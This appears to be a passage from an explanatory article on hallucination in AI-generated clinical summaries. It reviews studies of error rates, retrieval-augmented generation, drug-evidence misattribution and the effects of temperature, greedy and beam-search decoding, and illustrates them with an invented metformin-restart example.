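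Much of the difference between 1.47% and 42% disappears when both studies' hallucinations are counted per document. The 191 hallucinated sentences in 450 notes come to 0.42 per note. The 48 hallucinations in 100 emergency summaries come to 0.48 per summary, or 0.58 with the ten inaccuracies, which Asgari and colleagues would have counted.

Many of the errors in the emergency summaries resemble "Metformin was restarted". In 11 cases, GPT-4 added outpatient follow-up that nobody had arranged, such as appointments with rheumatology and neurology. In three, it added a plan to continue medications as prescribed, which the note didn't mention. A discharge summary normally includes follow-up and medication plans, so when the note lacks them, the request to write a summary conflicts with the instruction to add nothing.

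Most of the errors were minor. An emergency physician scored each one for potential harm on a scale of 0 to 7, and the hallucinations averaged 0.42. The 15 filled-in blanks would be rare in a hospital that uses its original notes. The model dates from 2023 and is now several generations old, so the 42% is best treated as a historical figure.

Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a more recent preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues, who evaluated a commercial product, Epic's inpatient summary tool, in a seven-hospital health system. The tool produced 706 summaries for 445 hospital stays. The researchers used 35 of the summaries to develop and validate an automated hallucination detector, then ran it on the other 671. The detector flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 atomic claims in those 671 summaries, or about seven claims per summary.

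The detector may have flagged some of these claims wrongly, but the headline counts them all as hallucinations. Doctors checked the detector's classifications of 295 claims from five summaries and disagreed with nine, an agreement rate of 96.95%. If the same pattern held elsewhere, the true hallucination rate would be between about 8.7%, if all nine were false alarms, and about 14.8%, if all nine were hallucinations the detector missed. The real uncertainty is wider, because five summaries are too few to show how the detector performs on unusual patients or other kinds of notes. Even at 8.7%, an average summary of 60 claims would contain about five unsupported ones.

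### No hallucinations in 135 letters

The most favourable result comes from a task in which the prompt contained the clinical facts the model needed. In the United States, insurers often require a doctor to justify a treatment before they agree to pay for it. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, Awan and Raza (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write these justification letters for 45 invented patients, all at temperature zero. Each prompt supplied the diagnosis and its code, the requested treatment and its dose, and the earlier treatments and their results. Awan and Raza confirmed no clinical hallucinations in the 135 letters.

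Zero errors in a sample doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If a proportion p of all such letters contained a hallucination, and letters were independent of each other, the chance of finding none in n letters would be (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This shortcut is called the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 135 letters it gives 3/135, or about 2.2%. A hospital sending 1,000 letters a month could therefore have hallucinations in up to about 22 of them, even though the study found none.

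That limit assumes the check would have caught every hallucination in all 135 letters, but Awan and Raza reviewed only five in detail, comparing each drug, dose, clinical value and trial with the prompt. The shortcut is inaccurate for a sample that small, and the exact formula gives an upper limit of 45%. Each model wrote only 45 letters, so even with perfect checking, the upper limit for a single model rises to about 6.4%.

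The result also depends on how hallucination is defined. The check covered drug names, trials, clinical data, diagnosis codes and insurers' policies. It did not cover billing codes, which appeared in 45 of the letters even though the prompt had no field for them. The models probably supplied these codes from what they learned in training. A correct billing code helps the insurer, but it may still be an unsupported claim. The same may be true of the follow-up plans in 19 letters. Reviewers in San Francisco counted such plans as hallucinations when the doctor's note didn't mention them.

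These letters aren't evidence that telling a model to use only the supplied data works, because their prompts didn't include that instruction. Awan and Raza withheld the insurers' criteria to see whether the models already knew them. The good result more likely came from complete information, and perhaps newer models, than from any restriction. Awan and Raza expect more errors when records are incomplete, as Mrs A's chart is, and a model has to fill the gaps from its training.

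### Testing the instruction on its own

None of these clinical studies isolated the effect of the instruction, which would require running the same model on the same notes with and without it, changing nothing else, and counting the unsupported claims. Williams and colleagues used a single prompt for both models. Chen and colleagues tightened their prompts during development but didn't publish error counts from before and after. Asgari and colleagues compared many prompts, but all six printed in the main paper forbid additions.

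The closest comparison is between the strict and soft modes in the experiment by Elchafei and colleagues. That experiment used guideline questions instead of patients' notes, and it scored answers against a reference instead of counting additions to a summary. The strict prompt also made two changes at once, barring outside knowledge and giving the model a specific reply to use when the evidence was insufficient. That reply may matter as much as the ban, because a model that has to fill in a discharge medication section needs something acceptable to write when the notes lack the information, such as "restart not recorded".

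A hospital could run the missing experiment on its own charts, with clinicians counting errors without knowing which prompt produced each summary. It would need many more than 25 notes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5% in the share of summaries with an unsupported claim, it would need about 435 summaries per group, assuming each group had different patients. The hospital could also delete one known fact from some charts, such as the entry recording that a drug was restarted, and count how often the model still writes that it was.

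## Removing outside sources

Removing outside sources makes a summary safer when the model only has to record what happened to a patient. But it can make errors more common when the model has to judge or advise, because the model must then rely on what it learned in training. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on medical questions rather than chart summaries, so the case for removing sources depends partly on how retrieval works.

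### How retrieval works

The usual way to add outside material is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* (Prabha, Collaco and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-step RAG system that Mayo Clinic researchers built to answer patients' questions after surgery.

1. The software builds an index. It cuts about 360 pages of postoperative advice into passages of up to 2,048 tokens, which overlap so that an instruction near a boundary keeps its context. An embedding model then converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
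2. When a question arrives, the same embedding model converts it into a vector.
3. The software scores the passages against the question and fetches the 20 with the highest scores.
4. It pastes those passages into the prompt, next to the question.
5. The model generates an answer from the combined prompt, one token at a time.

The score in step 3 has two parts:

score = 0.4 × similarity of meaning + 0.6 × overlap of words

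Similarity of meaning is often measured by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The Mayo team gave word overlap more weight because exact terms such as "drain output" matter clinically. They also found that fetching 10 passages sometimes missed relevant instructions, while fetching 30 sometimes brought in redundant or conflicting ones.

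A high retrieval score means only that a passage resembles the query. The passage may be false, outdated or inapplicable to this patient, but once it is in the prompt, it influences the model's choice of words just as the patient's notes do.

A request for a chart summary doesn't include a question to search with, so the software has to construct a query, perhaps from the diagnoses and medications. For Mrs A, that query might retrieve a passage advising doctors to restart metformin once the kidneys recover. "Restarted" was already the most likely next word in her draft summary, and this passage would probably make it even more likely.

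### Outside sources and the patient's own record

The same five steps also work for record selection. The software indexes Mrs A's notes instead of a guideline, so everything it fetches comes from her record.

Published descriptions often use "retrieval-augmented generation" (RAG) both for systems that retrieve outside literature and for systems that retrieve only from the patient's record. *heiDS at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (2025) describes its system as retrieval-augmented, yet the prompt requires answers grounded strictly in excerpts from clinical notes. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 157 health care studies and lists electronic health records among the "external" sources, alongside guidelines and medical literature. An error rate for "RAG" may therefore describe a model given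 textbook passages, selected patient notes, or a mixture.

"No retrieval" is just as ambiguous. A vendor may mean that no guidelines enter the prompt, while its software still selects 20 of a patient's 400 notes and omits an important one. A hospital should ask which collections the software searches and whether any text from outside the patient's chart reaches the model. Other patients' records count as outside text, even if they come from the same ward.

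Only 47 of the 157 studies evaluated the search separately from the final answer. In the rest, readers can't tell from the published results whether a wrong answer came from a bad search or from a model that misused good search results.

### What outside passages can add

Much of what a search fetches can be irrelevant. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts examined each stage of retrieval for 200 medical questions. The software fetched 16 passages per question from research papers, Wikipedia, guidelines and textbooks, and the experts judged only 22% of them relevant. The answers drew on irrelevant passages nearly twice as often as on relevant ones, and were up to 6% less factually accurate than the same models' answers without retrieval. Filtering out irrelevant passages and rewriting the queries improved accuracy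 on harder test sets, so part of the harm came from poor searching.

Retrieved text can also put another patient's findings into a report. Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts*, had a model write reports on 100 chest X-rays, with and without the reports of three similar X-rays from other patients, and compared the results with the radiologist's original reports. The share of the model's reports containing an unsupported finding was 32% without retrieval and 80% with it. In 76% of the reports written with retrieval, at least one unsupported finding also appeared in the retrieved text.

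Some of that overlap could be coincidence, since three full reports mention many findings. To measure how much, the team compared the reports written without retrieval with the text the model would have received. The overlap was 18%, far below the 76% with retrieval. The model also copied wording. In 95% of the reports written with retrieval, at least eight consecutive words matched another patient's report and did not occur in the radiologist's report on the X-ray in question. One copied phrase was "right breast is absent".

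The search itself caused much of the problem. For 24 of 28 X-rays with no disease, it retrieved at least one report describing disease, because the similarity score mostly reflected anatomy and the way the image was taken. Raising the required score wouldn't have helped, since the error rate was 84% in the quarter of cases with the closest matches and 80% in the quarter with the weakest.

Yet a developer who looked only at accuracy would have kept the retrieval. With it, an accuracy score that combines missed findings and wrongly added ones doubled from 0.201 to 0.402, because many of the copied findings happened to be correct.

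The exact rates won't apply to a hospital's summary tool. The X-rays came from just 27 patients, and the model was an old general-purpose one that missed most findings in every condition. It probably relied on the retrieved reports because it read images poorly, whereas a model summarising a chart is given the patient's notes as text. But the copying test is easy to reuse. A hospital that puts example cases in its prompt, as the Imperial team did, could search each draft for long runs of words that occur in the examples but not in the patient's notes.

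General guidance can also add follow-up plans that nobody made. If the software fetches a passage recommending a repeat chest X-ray six weeks after pneumonia, Mrs A's draft may state "Repeat chest X-ray in six weeks" when nobody has ordered one. *Position: Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* makes the related argument that answers to patients' questions can mislead by taking accurate sentences out of context.

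Outside sources also make the draft harder to check. A program that compares the draft with the whole prompt would find the six-week X-ray in the guideline passage and could accept it. If the prompt contained only Mrs A's data, the program would find no match for the X-ray.

Passages can also be out of date. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Versus GPT-4o for Patient-Facing Gynecological Cancer Information* lists outdated guidance among the risks of such systems. Removing outside sources eliminates old passages, but not the superseded advice in the model's training text.

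### Real evidence about the wrong drug

A retrieved passage can be genuine, current and correctly cited but concern the wrong drug. In *Deceptive Grounding*, Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) use the title phrase for answers that present real clinical evidence about one drug as evidence about another. For example, an answer to a doctor's question about drug X might cite a real trial of drug Y and attribute its results to X. A check for invented references would miss this error, as would a check that each claim appears in a retrieved document.

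In a controlled test of 13 models, the rate of deceptive grounding ranged from 8% to 87% under the conditions most likely to provoke it. Extra medical training didn't protect against this, and models that had it reached rates of up to 86.7%.

The error rates from ordinary use are lower and matter more to a hospital. A RAG system already in service made this error for 7.8% of 740 drug-disease pairs, or about 58. The rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs. Caruzzo and colleagues also tested a check for whether the cited evidence concerns the drug in question. About 97% of the answers it flagged contained the error, and it caught 98.7% of all answers that did. A hospital that needs outside evidence could therefore keep using it and add this check.

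In another experiment, the researchers removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents. Misattribution disappeared, but in the cases where the models had failed, they now invented claims with no source instead of answering correctly or declining to answer. All the remaining failures were of this kind, because the questions still required evidence that the models didn't have.

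A summary of Mrs A's stay doesn't need trial evidence about metformin, so removing that evidence leaves no such gap. But a draft can still misattribute information from her own chart. If a nurse had recorded that Mrs A's sister reacted badly to codeine, the draft could list codeine among Mrs A's own allergies.

### Summaries with and without outside text

None of these experiments added guidelines to a patient's chart and counted the unsupported claims in the resulting summary. The closest is *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026), which tested summaries of clinical trials. Three models, run at temperature zero, summarised the registry records of 200 trials for doctors, patients and insurers. They wrote 1,800 summaries from the trial record alone and another 1,800 with ten abstracts of published papers added. A smaller language model then estimated whether the trial record supported each sentence.

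The outside text did no measurable harm on average. With it, the share of supported sentences rose by 0.013, or about one more in 77. The difference is statistically significant because the sample is large, but few readers would notice it.

The design also leaves the cause of the gain unclear. Both prompts barred information that was not in the trial record, but the prompt with abstracts repeated the ban, and that repetition alone might explain so small a gain. The abstracts also came from papers linked to trials in the registry, so some may have described the trial that the model was summarising, whereas a pneumonia guideline does not describe Mrs A.

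The experiment is weak evidence against the claim that any outside text in the prompt will corrupt a summary. A model given a clear instruction can apparently leave most of that text out. But a few summaries can contain serious additions without changing the average much, and removing the outside text guarantees that no additions come from it.

A more dramatic result, from an experiment with 100 synthetic patient vignettes, deserves little weight. GPT-4o-mini processed each vignette under four conditions, with three random seeds for each:

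| Condition | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|
| Baseline model | 5.0% |
| Retrieval over raw clinical text | 43.6% |
| Structured patient data, one pass | 8.4% |
| Structured patient data, several steps with checking | 21.1% |

The retrieval comparison doesn't test the removal of outside sources, because the software retrieved clinical text, not guidelines or drug references. The almost ninefold increase in unsupported claims with retrieval is at most evidence about how software selects and presents a patient's data.

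The published figures also contradict each other. The abstract describes 8.4% as a 40% reduction from the baseline, but 8.4% is two thirds higher than the 5.0% baseline. A 40% reduction to 8.4% would require a baseline of 14.0%. Either the baseline or the comparison is wrong, and the abstract doesn't show which. On these figures, the several-step version also had the lowest rate of missed contraindications despite its many unsupported claims, so the version with the fewest unsupported claims wasn't the best on every measure.

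### Tasks that need more than the record

Checking a prescription requires facts that a patient's chart rarely contains, such as the maximum dose of each drug. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, tested a model on 213 prescriptions from a teaching hospital in China. In one mode, the model reviewed each prescription using only what it had learned in training. In the other, the software also gave it the relevant sections of each drug's package insert, the official information sheet. Both modes used greedy decoding.

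The model reviewed each prescription both with and without the inserts. Without them, its reviews of 42 prescriptions (19.7%) contained hallucinations, which were wrong dosing advice, invented drug interactions and false indications. With them, 10 reviews (4.7%) did. For 33 prescriptions, only the review without inserts contained a hallucination, and for one, only the review with inserts did.

Here a hallucination meant a statement that contradicted the package insert or established clinical guidance. An invented statement such as "Metformin was restarted" would not count, because no insert contradicts it. The result therefore shows that drug information reduces errors about drugs, but it is not evidence about invented events in a patient's history.

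The software also looked up each drug by its code instead of searching for similar text. This avoided the main weakness of ordinary retrieval, which can fetch the insert for a drug that merely resembles the right one. If a code had no match, the software flagged the drug for a pharmacist. But errors persisted when the prompt contained several inserts. Of the ten remaining hallucinations, eight concerned drug interactions, mostly in prescriptions for more than two drugs.

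In the study's crossover part, two junior pharmacists each reviewed some prescriptions unaided and others with the model's alerts, which drew on the inserts. They missed 45% of the inappropriate prescriptions when unaided and 2% with the alerts. More experienced pharmacists might gain less. The study also didn't test alerts without the inserts, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the outside information.

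Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with guideline questions. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, they asked five models 50 questions about a German guideline on mouth cancer, with and without passages from it. According to an automated judge, 42% of answers contained hallucinated content without the passages, compared with 4% with them. The team relied on that judge because their human experts correctly guessed which answers had used the guideline 98.5% of the time, which could have biased their ratings.

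Kim, Sohn and colleagues found almost the opposite, and the collections searched probably explain much of the difference. Vollmer and colleagues took their questions from the guideline that the software searched, so the guideline always contained the answer. Kim, Sohn and colleagues searched a huge mixed collection, and the 16 passages together covered only a third of the statements that a correct answer needed. Results also vary between narrow topics. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites one comparison in which retrieval eliminated hallucinations about contrast media for scans, and another in which it lowered the accuracy of two out of three models on antibiotics to prevent heart infection.

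In the Mayo Clinic comparison, most of the accuracy gain from retrieval came from 30 questions unrelated to surgery, where the only correct response was to decline. Overall accuracy on 150 questions was 68% for the plain model and 91.3% with retrieval, a difference of 35 correct answers, 27 of which came from those 30 questions. The retrieval system had instructions for such questions, while the plain model received only the question and declined none of them.

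On the 120 questions about recovery and emergencies, the plain model answered 102 correctly (85%) and the retrieval system 110 (91.7%), a difference that could be due to chance. A version that combined retrieval with extra training on 450 example answers got 116 correct (96.7%), significantly more than the plain model. The reference answers came from the same material as the collection the retrieval systems searched, which would tend to favour those systems.

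### Recording and advising

Mrs A's hospital should generate the account of her stay without outside sources. Her notes contain everything needed to write "Metformin held on day 1, no restart recorded", and a guideline passage could only make the model more likely to write what usually happens instead. The model's parametric knowledge has the same effect, so removing outside sources lowers the risk of "Metformin was restarted" but does not eliminate it.

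Deciding whether she should restart metformin is a different task, which requires both current prescribing information and her latest kidney results. The prescription checker in China had the package inserts but no laboratory results, so it could not have judged whether the drug was safe for a patient whose creatinine had been 2.1 four days earlier.

Writing a discharge summary involves both tasks, often in neighbouring sections. The hospital could have the model write the account of the stay from the notes alone, then run a separate medication review with access to drug information. The software would show the discharging doctor the review's suggestions and their sources, and add to the summary only the suggestions the doctor accepts.

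*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes another arrangement, in which a model first writes an answer without retrieval and software then checks each claim against guidelines. This suits medical advice, where the guideline is the right standard. When the text describes a hospital stay, the software has to check it against the patient's record, because a guideline that supports restarting metformin doesn't show whether the patient restarted it.

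## Always choosing the most probable word

Greedy decoding prevents errors caused by an unlucky random draw, but it makes the model repeat any error that it ranks first. Premise 3 of the argument for trusting Mrs A's summary, that the most probable wording is the supported one, is therefore true only where the model already ranks the supported wording first.

Developers choose a low temperature for different reasons. The primer *Demystifying Large Language Models for Medicine* recommends starting at zero to make results reproducible. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside system and lists a temperature of 0.2 among its measures against hallucination. Only the use against hallucination depends on premise 3.

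### What temperature changes

Temperature enters the softmax formula as a number that divides every score:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here p_i is the probability of token i, z_i is its score, T is the temperature, and exp(x) means e^x. At T = 1, this is the softmax formula given earlier.

Suppose that Mrs A's draft has reached "metformin was" and that only three words can follow. The scores are invented.

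| Next word | Score | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| restarted | 2.0 | 0.53 | 0.67 | always |
| held | 1.6 | 0.35 | 0.30 | never |
| continued | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.03 | never |

At T = 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 4.95 and 1.65, which add up to 13.99, so "restarted" has a probability of 7.39/13.99, or 0.53. Halving the temperature doubles every score before the exponential, which widens the gaps between scores. At T = 0.1 the probability of "restarted" is 0.98. The formula doesn't work at T = 0 because it would divide by zero, so software takes the top-ranked token at that setting.

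The notes support only "held". Random sampling at T = 1 produces it about one time in three, but greedy decoding never does. Lowering the temperature nearly eliminates "continued", which contradicts the day 1 entry, but most of the probability that "continued" loses goes to "restarted".

If the first two scores are swapped, so that "held" has 2.0 and "restarted" has 1.6, greedy decoding always writes "held", the supported word, whereas sampling at T = 1 writes an unsupported word 47% of the time. Greedy decoding's result differs from the previous example only because the model ranks the words differently.

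Changing the temperature doesn't change that ranking, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number keeps them in the same order. The scores depend on the prompt, so a different prompt can change the ranking. For example, adding a note that nobody restarted the metformin could make "held" the most probable word.

The example also shows why an experiment might find that temperature hardly affects the average error rate. Among 100 patients, half with the original scores and half with the swapped ones, greedy decoding would write an unsupported word for exactly 50, and sampling at T = 1 would do so for about 56. The totals are close, even though greedy decoding is always right for half the patients and always wrong for the other half.

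Greedy decoding has a clearer advantage when the model ranks the right word first almost everywhere but gives a little probability to many wrong ones. Suppose sampling has a 0.1% chance of introducing an error at each of a summary's 300 tokens. About 26% of summaries (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) would then contain at least one such error, and greedy decoding would avoid all of these errors.

Developers can also exclude unlikely words without using greedy decoding. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, draws from the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.8 at T = 1, Mrs A's summary could contain "restarted" or "held" but never "continued".

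*Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), which deals with industrial uses, leaves temperature out of its methods for reducing hallucination, for much the same reason. Lowering the temperature can reduce variation between runs, but it can't prevent errors caused by missing or incorrect associations in the model. The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) lists greedy search and low-temperature sampling among the methods that can increase hallucination. With the original scores, greedy decoding does so for Mrs A by removing her one-in-three chance of a correct sentence.

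### The most probable sentence

Greedy decoding doesn't necessarily produce the most probable sentence either, because it chooses each token without looking at what can follow.

Take another set of invented figures. After "Metformin was", the model gives "restarted" a probability of 0.6 and "held" 0.4. The notes contain no date for a restart, so after "restarted" the probability spreads over several continuations, and the best of them, "before", gets 0.4. After "held" the model gives "on" 0.9, because the notes date that entry. The probability of each two-word sequence is the product of its steps:

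restarted before: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

held on: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

Greedy decoding commits to "restarted" at the first step and never finds the more probable sequence.

Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial sentences at once. The number it keeps is the beam width. With a width of two, the software keeps both "restarted" and "held", extends each with its likely next tokens, and scores every result by adding the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, which gives the same ranking as multiplying the probabilities. "Held on" scores −1.02 and "restarted before" scores −1.43, so "held on" now ranks first. The software then keeps the best two sequences and repeats the process. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the computation grows in proportion to the beam width. Beam search can still miss the most probable sentence if its opening words score too low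 to be kept.

In this example, the more probable sequence happens to be the supported one. With different probabilities, beam search could find an unsupported sentence that greedy decoding misses.

In practice, beam search has tended to produce more faithful summaries, at least from older and smaller models. *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) investigated whether a wider search makes summaries more faithful and what random sampling does to them. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, report that earlier research generally favoured beam search, then measure the difference again. Their models wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. An automatic measure called AlignScore estimated how well each source supported its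 summary. These are the scores for news:

| Model | Beam search | Greedy | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 58.9 | 19.2 |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 50.5 | 17.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 86.1 | 83.6 | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 7B | 82.5 | 80.5 | 60.2 |

Beam search scored higher than greedy decoding by 3.0 points with BART and 9.2 with GPT-J, the two older models, but by only 2.5 and 2.0 points with the newer ones. On Reddit posts, beam search improved the newer models' scores by 0.7 and 1.2 points. The advantage of beam search may therefore be very small for the much larger models that hospitals use.

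The gap between greedy decoding and random sampling is much wider, at 16 and 20 points for the two newer models on news. This is the best evidence here that greedy decoding makes summaries more faithful. However, the models were small and sampled from the full vocabulary, where unlikely words have the most chance to cause errors. Sampling should reduce faithfulness less in a larger model with a top-p limit.

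Ye and colleagues also trained the models to give more factual summaries a higher probability. They had each model write pairs of similar summaries, used two automatic measures to pick the more factual summary in each pair, and discarded pairs on which the measures disagreed. With beam search used both before and after training, BART's score on news rose from 61.9 to 86.6, about eight times the gain from replacing greedy decoding with beam search. Llama gained only 2.6 points from the training and DeepSeek 0.7, either because these newer models had less to correct or because this training could correct less of it.

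The difference is smaller in medical text. *A Comparative Study of Decoding Strategies in Medical Text Generation* (Presacan, Nik and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 decoding methods on five tasks, using models of up to 14 billion parameters. Beam search had the best average rank. Deterministic methods as a group beat random ones by a median of 0.0029 on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. This difference was tiny but statistically significant. The study used the best-scoring settings for each method, and the temperatures it tried for temperature sampling went as low as 0.3, which may have narrowed the gap.

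One of the five tasks was summarisation, but the models summarised research articles and were scored on word overlap with the published abstracts. No two methods differed significantly on this task. For Llama 8B, greedy decoding scored 0.225, temperature sampling 0.226 and beam search 0.237. Word overlap is also a poor guide to whether the source supports a summary, as it was for discharge summaries.

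### Temperature in summarisation

Changing the temperature had almost no effect on faithfulness in a test of recent large models. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had people compare human-written summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open models. The temperature test used 120 documents drawn from Chinese novels, research papers, news, recorded scientific talks and European legislation. Three people assessed each set of summaries without knowing who or what wrote them.

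The human summaries won 68% of the comparisons on faithfulness at temperature zero and 69% at both 0.3 and 0.7. The human summaries were the same each time, so a real change in the models' faithfulness should have changed these win rates. But with 120 documents, a shift of a few points could go unnoticed, and a win rate doesn't measure how many unsupported claims a summary contains.

Changing the prompt made more difference. With the detailed instruction, the human summaries had a 68% win rate over the models' summaries on faithfulness. That rate rose to 74% with a one-sentence instruction, so the models did worse, and fell to 64% when the models had to check their drafts against the source and revise them.

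*Clinical Text Summarization* tested temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on clinical summaries with GPT-3.5. The team found that 0.1 performed best and used it for all their models. This supports a low temperature, but the comparison was a quick search for good settings with one old model. The team also called a low value intuitively appropriate for factual summaries, but they didn't test higher values with the other models.

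*Grounded Optimization* (2026) tested another task that requires staying close to a source, in which GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, rewrote personal documents. Without special safeguards, software detected an average of 2.48 errors per document at temperature zero and 1.80 at temperature 1, but the number of errors varied so much between documents that this fall could easily be chance. With the full set of safeguards, the average rose from 0.12 to 0.24. The totals imply about 25 documents at each setting, so those two averages represent only three and six errors.

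None of these results shows how many unsupported claims a current model adds to a patient's discharge summary at different temperatures. A hospital running the blinded prompt comparison suggested earlier could also test this by keeping the prompt fixed and comparing temperature zero with the supplier's default.

### A caution in the prompt against a lower temperature

*Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison between changing the prompt and changing the temperature. It tested clinical decision support with 300 patient cases, each containing one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. The fabrications included a test named "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign" (HealthDay, *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*). Physicians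 validated the cases, which came in short and long versions with the same medical content.

Omar and colleagues ran 300 cases through six models under three conditions: default settings, a prompt designed to reduce hallucination, and temperature zero. This produced 5,400 outputs. They counted an output as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the fabricated detail in the case.

A cautionary prompt reduced the average hallucination rate across the six models from 66% to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six, the rate fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero did not significantly reduce hallucinations. Short cases produced slightly more hallucinations than long ones.

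A non-significant result doesn't rule out a real effect, but in this study the effect would have to be small. With 1,800 outputs per condition, the study would have had almost a 90% chance of detecting a fall of five percentage points if the outputs were independent. The cautionary prompt produced a fall of 22 percentage points.

The softmax formula may explain this. If the prompt contains "serum neurostatin", a model may give its highest scores to words used to interpret the result, because texts that mention a test usually explain it. At temperature zero, the model then selects those words every time. A warning that the case may contain errors can lower their scores and raise the scores of words used to question the test.

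The false information in this experiment came from the prompt, and the outputs were not summaries. A summary that only repeated the invented test would be faithful to its source, while one that explained what the result meant for the patient would contain an unsupported claim. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how often a model would invent a restart of Mrs A's metformin. It does show that a warning can change an answer where temperature zero does not, and *New model old risks sociodemographic bias and adversarial hallucinations vulnerability* reports that a prompt also cut the rate for GPT-5 from 65% to 7.67%.

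### Other clinical tasks

Most experiments on clinical questions and data extraction also find little change between low temperatures and 1. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models*, Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues (2026) gave four small models health questions with supporting text. Software broke each answer into simple statements and scored its similarity to a reference answer and to the supplied text. For three models, most scores moved by only 0.01 to 0.02 between temperatures of 0 and 1, and several were highest at a temperature of 0.3.

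The fourth model, Falcon-7B, got worse at higher temperatures on both consumer health and biomedical research questions. On the consumer health questions, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced its answers' similarity to the reference answers from 0.604 to 0.466, and to the supplied text from 0.646 to 0.520. Falcon was the weakest model at every setting, and it may have spread more probability over unsuitable words. A hospital that runs a small model on its own computers therefore has more reason to keep the temperature low.

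Extraction accuracy was stable over an even wider range of temperatures. In *The Impact of Temperature on Extracting Information From Clinical Trial Publications*, GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.983 at temperature zero and 0.981 at 1.5. At 2.0, about 7% of its outputs no longer had the required format, but the rest were as accurate as before.

*Exploring Temperature Effects on Large Language Models Across Various Clinical Tasks* (Patel, Timsina and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on real emergency records from 1,283 patients at Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. The models predicted death in hospital and length of stay, and assigned a diagnosis code, at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0. Accuracy was stable on all three tasks, but it is a poor measure for predicting deaths. Only about 5% of the patients died, so predicting survival for everyone would have been right about 95% of the time, more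 often than any of the models. On a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance, GPT-3.5's ability to separate patients who died from those who survived fell from 0.68 at the lowest temperature to 0.62 at the highest.

Two experiments found large losses at higher temperatures. Jarrett, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy*, ran each of four emergency cases through GPT-4o 250 times at each of five temperatures, both with and without physical examination findings. With the findings, GPT-4o put the correct diagnosis first in all 1,000 runs at temperature zero and in 89.4% at temperature 1. Accuracy fell from 100% to 70.4% for an infection of the bile ducts but stayed at 100% for carbon monoxide poisoning.

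Those figures are what the formula predicts when the model ranks the right answer first, because random draws can then only make the results worse. If GPT-4o had favoured a wrong diagnosis in one of the four cases, temperature zero would have repeated that mistake in nearly all 250 runs. Four teaching cases, each with a single unambiguous diagnosis, are too few to show how often the top-ranked answer is right in ordinary practice. The runs also varied at temperature zero, where each case still produced an average of 4.5 different diagnoses although every answer listed only three.

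The other large loss was on multiple-choice medical exam questions. According to *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), accuracy fell from 50% at near-zero temperature to 18% at temperature 1 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 39% to 12% for Qwen3 8B. On two sets of general questions, neither model lost more than five points. Random guessing on the exam would give 25%, so 12% suggests that many answers were unusable, perhaps because random sampling disrupted their format. These results are a good reason to avoid high temperatures with small models, but they are weak evidence about whether high temperatures make models invent facts.

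Raising the temperature may affect timing more than other content. *MI-CXR* (2026) tested models on series of chest X-rays. At a temperature of 0.7, the models became worse or less consistent at locating events in time, while their descriptions of change did not get systematically better or worse. The task used images, but events in a discharge summary also have to be dated correctly.

With some models, a hospital can't choose greedy decoding. For its main results, *HalluHard* (2026), a test of hallucination in long conversations, used the default temperature for the GPT models because the setting was not adjustable. It used 1.0 for Google's Gemini models because Google strongly recommends that value for Gemini 3. The paper also found that temperature had a negligible effect. A few months later, Liu and colleagues did set the temperature to zero for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so whether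 a hospital can choose greedy decoding depends on the model version and how the hospital gets access to it. A hospital whose supplier promises greedy decoding should ask which model the promise covers.

### What a single answer hides

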